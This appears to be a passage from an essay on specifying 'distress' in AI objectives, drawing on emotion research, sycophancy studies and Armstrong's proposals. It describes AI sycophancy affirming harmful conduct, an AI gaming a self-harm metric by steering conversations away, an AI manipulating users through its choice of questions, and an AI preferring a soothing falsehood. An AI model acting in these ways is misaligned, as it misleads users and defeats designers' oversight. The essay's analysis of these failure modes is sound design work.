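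A rival rule counts a sentence as true if it is true on *at least one* reading. This lets Fred say more true things, but some ordinary reasoning fails. If one ant ate a grape and the other ate a raisin, "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley ate a raisin" are both true, although no ant ate both.

Neither rule makes "never distress a user" a good instruction. Suppose the admissible readings of "distress" are a racing pulse, a report of feeling bad and lasting guilt. On Field's rule, the AI breaks the instruction only if it causes all three. This lets it tell the woman in the introduction her ghost story and answer honestly about her brother, but also lets it terrify a user who did not ask for a story, as long as the user feels no lasting guilt. On the rival rule, the AI breaks the instruction if it causes any of the three, so it must neither tell the story nor give the honest answer. Each reading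 designers add can only make the instruction more permissive on Field's rule and stricter on the rival rule.

However, designers may not have to resolve every uncertainty. Papineau (1996) argues that definitions of scientific terms are imprecise, but that this is usually harmless because it seldom leaves unclear what a term refers to. Scientists need to refine a definition only when the reference is unclear. Similarly, a company needs to refine its definition of "distress" only where different readings would lead its AI to act differently.

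### Whatever emotion science decides

A company could tell its AI to avoid anything that emotion researchers currently classify as distress, and update the rule when the researchers change their minds. This would protect users from refuted ideas. But researchers do not agree closely enough for the rule to settle difficult cases.

For *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About* (2016), Ekman e-mailed 248 researchers, 60 per cent of whom replied. He asked his critic James Russell to check the questions and the selection of participants. Of those who replied, 88 per cent saw compelling evidence that some aspect of emotion is universal. Such evidence existed for signals in the face or voice according to 80 per cent, for physiology according to 51 per cent, and for appraisal according to 44 per cent. About half said their research treated emotions as discrete, 11 per cent as constructed, and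 30 per cent used both approaches.

Ekman then asked the 74 per cent who accepted discrete emotions, alone or alongside dimensions such as pleasantness, which of 18 emotions they considered empirically established. The table gives some of the results.

| Emotion | Share who considered it established |
|---|---|
| Anger | 91% |
| Fear | 90% |
| Disgust | 86% |
| Sadness | 80% |
| Guilt | 37% |
| Pain | 28% |
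| Gratitude | 6% |

If the company's AI recognised only the states that most of the surveyed researchers accepted, it would try to spare users disgust but not guilt or pain. The researchers judged the evidence for each category, not how much the state matters to the person feeling it. The survey also left out researchers who use only qualitative methods, and Ekman ran it in 2014, before Siegel and colleagues' large review of bodily changes.

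Other surveys have found less agreement about what emotion is. In 2010 Izard asked scientists to define emotion, and Widen and Russell (2010) took their disagreement as a reason to doubt that it is a useful scientific concept. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, 81 of 100 animal researchers defined emotion. Their definitions drew on four common elements: a trigger, an effect on behaviour, a subjective experience and communication with others. About half combined two or more.

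The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) gives the example of a puff of air to the eye. The puff is unpleasant and surprising, makes a person blink and shed tears, and has effects that outlast it. Some researchers consider this enough to call the response an emotion. Others call it an "affective state" and reserve "emotion" for responses that involve interpreting the situation. The company's AI would have to change its objective whenever the prevailing definition changed, even though the puff would be just as unpleasant.

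A new definition could also leave out what the company cares about. *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* argues that "emotion" has failed as an umbrella term and proposes a narrower meaning, close to Darwin's emphasis on expression. This might help scientists communicate, but an AI objective based on it would be about people's expressions more than their feelings. The company also can't wait for scientists to settle on one of the main theories, because neither basic emotion theorists nor constructionists set out to say what an AI should avoid.

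### Less unpleasantness

An objective of minimising unpleasantness needs no list of emotions. The AI would estimate how bad people feel and choose whatever made them feel less bad. It could recognise misery that has no name. The objective would not need changing if psychologists divided anger into several kinds, and it would also cover infants and animals if designers could find a way to measure how they feel.

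Its main fault is that it counts all relief from distress as good, even when a mourner would rather keep grieving. It also gives the AI a reason to choose a pleasant distraction over a difficult conversation that would end a quarrel.

Designers could reduce these problems by considering a longer period. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, start from the idea that emotions help people adapt to their surroundings and achieve their goals. They argue that all the major theories of emotion accept some version of this. In their proposal, an AI should serve people at three levels:

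- a person's particular concerns, such as passing an exam
- the person's well-being as a whole, which requires weighing these concerns against one another over time
- the well-being of everyone the AI's actions affect

On this view, bad feelings can be useful. A researcher whose work fails may think harder and find a better approach because they feel frustrated and disappointed. Years of pleasant moments also may not amount to well-being, since gambling can stay exciting while it ruins a person's finances and friendships.

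Yin and colleagues would collect records of emotional events from many individuals to learn what serves people in the long run. Participants would report their feelings several times a day and describe the day's main events afterwards. Researchers would use virtual reality to study rare or dangerous situations. A program would then use these records to build a simulation of each person, and the AI would practise on the simulations.

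This is a better target than momentary pleasure, and its third level would give the AI a reason to consider the woman's brother as well as the woman. But the proposal includes no method for weighing the levels when they conflict. If her guilt keeps her awake but leads her to treat her brother better, someone still has to decide how much lost sleep the better treatment justifies. The records would also be extremely intrusive. Yin and colleagues say their aim is to clarify the challenges, not to provide a finished system.

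### A separate rule for each state

If distress covers several kinds of state, designers could write a rule for each. The AI might help a panicking user breathe slowly, let a mourner talk, and ask a user who feels guilty what happened. It would not try to reduce the fear that someone wants from a ghost story. Griffiths's view of emotion supports this approach. Designers could also test each rule separately, so that a good average score would not hide a failure with grief.

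However, an AI can apply the right rule only if it identifies the state correctly, and emotion detectors often disagree. It also needs to know the cause. Yin and colleagues describe a tutoring system that responded to six emotions. When a learner looked afraid, the system first imitated the fear with its own face and voice, then became cheerful to encourage them. This might suit a pupil who was nervous about a test, but it would do little for one who was afraid of a parent's reaction to the result.

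People can also be in several states at once. A daughter who missed her father's last phone call may be grieving, guilty and unable to sleep. The rule for grief allows her to dwell on the call, while a rule for panic would have her think about something else. The designers would need a further rule for such conflicts, and neither state's theory could supply it. If guilt is itself a mixture, the rule for guilt may also need to be divided.

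### What people report or want

A company could instead let users decide what counts as distress. In the simplest version, a state counts if the person says it does. In a more demanding version, it counts if the person would want to be rid of it after thinking about it calmly. Under the second version, fear from the ghost story doesn't count as distress, and the woman's grief may not either.

An advantage of the simple version is that the person can usually be asked, but it treats their answer as final. The Transmitter explains that memory tests have correct answers, whereas no one else can check how anxious or happy a person is. People's reports are therefore necessary, even though they depend on how the question is worded and can change when a device suggests a feeling.

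Users may also approve of things that are bad for them or for other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harmful behaviour. In experiments reported in the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers more highly than those of a less flattering model, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. An AI that relied on such ratings could become sycophantic, as GPT-4o did.

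The more demanding version could avoid this, because a person who thought calmly might not want flattery. But nobody can observe what a user *would* want, so the AI has to guess. Training on quick feedback would favour the guess that she would want comfort, because the AI can easily confirm it by comforting her and asking whether she is pleased. Confirming that she would eventually be grateful for an unwelcome truth may take months.

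### Concrete harms

A company could avoid emotion words and instead list outcomes to prevent, such as self-harm, lost sleep, losing touch with friends, or believing something false about one's own conduct. Most of these are easier to check than feelings. Clinicians with different theories of sadness can still agree that a patient has not slept for three nights. The law already partly does this when it requires chatbots to respond to talk of suicide.

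Such a list is a good minimum, but it would miss much distress, since someone can be miserable for years while sleeping well and seeing friends every week. Even without the word "distress", the objective would still rely on proxies, which an AI can improve without helping anyone. For example, if the company counted how often users mentioned self-harm, its AI could lower the count by steering conversations away from the subject, and the users at greatest risk would get less help.

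Designers also tend to reintroduce emotion terms when they explain their lists. For example, losing touch with a friend is usually a harm, but leaving a cruel friend may not be, partly because of how the friendship made the person feel.

### Several readings and a question

In Armstrong's approach, the AI considers several interpretations of its objective. It acts when they agree on what to do, and otherwise chooses cautiously or asks for more information. For example, an AI that was unsure whether a user wanted to calm down or to repair a friendship could ask which mattered more to her. This approach suits the current evidence and follows Papineau's advice to refine a term only where its imprecision matters.

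The quality of the questions then matters a great deal. A person might answer yes to both "Would you like to feel better?" and "Do you want to put this right with your friend?", but each question would send the conversation in a different direction. Armstrong warns that an AI able to predict the answers could in effect choose its own objective by choosing its questions. He suggests giving it examples of questions that people have labelled manipulative or honest, but he expects that a sufficiently capable AI could still steer people to a particular answer while asking only questions that passed as honest.

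Asking users what they mean by distress also has practical problems. A person having a panic attack needs help first, and a user who must answer a question before every reply will soon stop using the system. And the AI cannot ask about an interpretation that nobody has thought of.

### Guilt about a friend

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user has told other people her friend's secret, and the friend is badly hurt. The user tells an AI that she feels guilty. The AI can lead her through a calming exercise, tell her falsely that it was not her fault, or help her to apologise. The table shows how much relief each option brings on three measures. A negative score means the option makes things worse.

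| Option | Bodily arousal | Reported unpleasantness | Guilt | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming exercise | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Falsehood | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Help with an apology | −1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | −1 |

The AI's choice would depend on the measure. An AI that aimed to reduce arousal would choose the exercise, one that aimed to reduce reported unpleasantness would choose the falsehood, and one that aimed to reduce guilt would help with the apology.

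Armstrong has proposed detecting this sort of conflict by adding up the best score available on each measure, then subtracting the highest total that any single option achieves. (In his version, a measure counts for more if it is simple and fits the training examples well, but here all three count equally.) The difference is zero if one option is best on every measure. Here the best scores are 6, 7 and 7, which add up to 20, and the highest total is 16. The difference is 4, so the AI cannot do its best on every measure at once.

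Detecting the conflict does not resolve it. The falsehood has the highest total score, with 16 points against 11 and 7. It also wins under the cautious rule of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest, because it never scores below 3. This rule is closely related to Field's. The sentence "this relieves her distress by at least 3 points" is true of the falsehood on every measure, but not of the other two options.

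The result does not depend on treating a point of arousal as equal to a point of guilt. A majority rule would choose the falsehood, which does better than the exercise on two of the three measures and better than the apology on two. In a weighted sum, the apology would win only if guilt had more than four-fifths of the total weight.

These methods all favour the falsehood because it brings relief. None of the columns records whether she hurt her friend, so no way of combining them can take this into account. The columns also leave out the friend, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest could matter. Their preprint reports that sycophantic answers lowered participants' willingness to repair a conflict by 28 per cent in a hypothetical situation and by 10 per cent in a live chat. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or include their point of view.

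### Adding a condition about warranted emotion

To account for the missing fact, the objective could forbid the AI from relieving a warranted emotion by persuading the person that it is unwarranted. Her guilt is warranted, so the AI could not tell her the falsehood.

The condition has to exclude the falsehood entirely, because refusing to count relief from guilt would only lower its score. The exercise would then score 6 + 4 = 10 and the falsehood 3 + 7 = 10, a tie, because believing the falsehood also makes her feel less bad in general.

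With the falsehood ruled out, the exercise scores best under both the sum and the cautious rule. It would calm her, but she would feel almost as guilty and her friend would still be hurt. The AI can instead lead her through the exercise and then help with the apology. If the effects add up, this combination scores 5, 5 and 8, for a total of 18, and beats either option alone under both rules. The condition is still needed when combinations are allowed, because the exercise followed by the falsehood would score 9, 11 and 7, for a total of 27.

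A rule against lying would also exclude the falsehood. It is simpler to apply than a rule about warranted emotion and does not need a theory of guilt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. A passage quoted in Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* sets higher standards of honesty than many people apply to themselves, and mentions the white lies people tell to make others feel good.

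The two rules differ when an AI misleads someone without lying. It could tell the user that friends often fall out and that she has always been kind. Both statements might be true and still leave her believing that she had done nothing wrong. The condition about warranted emotion forbids this, but it allows the AI to relieve guilt completely when the guilt is mistaken.

The condition is harder to apply than the example suggests. The AI hears only the user's side, and an anxious person may describe an innocent remark as a betrayal. Guilt can also be warranted but excessive, as it might be if it kept her from eating for a week. And people disagree about when guilt is warranted. Someone whose family expects her to give up a career to care for a parent may feel guilty for refusing, and an AI that judged her guilt warranted would be taking her family's side. It could ask what happened and help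 her think it through, but designers cannot make the condition neutral between moral views.

### Whether an objective needs a natural kind

These difficulties might seem to have little to do with natural kinds. Barrett and Westlin (2021) describe a category as any grouping of things that people treat as similar for some purpose. A company that wants to avoid treating its users badly could group states for that purpose, even if the states had no common mechanism. Gardeners can similarly remove weeds even though weeds are only a normative kind, grouped together because people don't want them.

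People have also made progress with a concept before they understood what underlies it. As The Transmitter notes, the thermometer dates from the seventeenth century and thermodynamics from the nineteenth. In Armstrong's moral example, the American founders wrote that all men are created equal, and later generations extended the idea to votes for women without discovering a mechanism that all cases of equality share. Armstrong thinks that human values have no hidden essence that would guarantee a correct extension, but that people can still extend them well or badly.

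This argument is strong on what an objective should include, but weaker on how an AI should pursue it, because the AI has to predict the effects of its actions. Many weedkillers kill dandelions but leave grasses unharmed, so a gardener who knows only that dandelions and couch grass are both weeds may choose one that works only on the dandelions. Similarly, an AI might learn from thousands of conversations that reassurance relieves exam nerves, and then offer the same reassurance to someone in mourning. Exam nerves and grief both belong in the objective, but what the AI learned about one may not hold for the other.

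Yin and colleagues explain why more data of the same sort may not solve this problem. A program can learn that frowning people are often angry without knowing whether a particular person would still be angry if she smiled. For that, it needs to know what causes what. Correlations can also stop holding once the AI begins to intervene, as the correlation between fever and infection does when doctors give patients paracetamol. Yin and colleagues cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's finding that an agent must learn a causal model to cope with large changes in its circumstances. One such model might be enough if all distress had the same mechanism, but if there are several mechanisms, the AI needs to learn several models, and evidence from one group of states will not be enough.

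Language models weaken this reply a little. They already use everyday emotion words well, so they can probably recognise many unfamiliar cases without information about a common mechanism. Their training data may also cover what helps mourners and what helps nervous students. But then they would be relying on separate information about separate states, which a designer would expect to need if distress were not a natural kind.

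Designers could test whether training on some kinds of distress carries over to others. They could train a model to help people with exam nerves and loneliness, then check whether it had become better at helping people with grief or guilt, both at the end of the conversation and a few months later. If it improved about as much with grief and guilt, a single objective might be safe to use more widely. If it improved only with exam nerves and loneliness, or became worse with the others, the designers would need to train and test for these states separately, even if their instruction used one word for all of them. Armstrong regards the question of how easily human values can be extended as more experimental than theoretical, and the same is true of distress.
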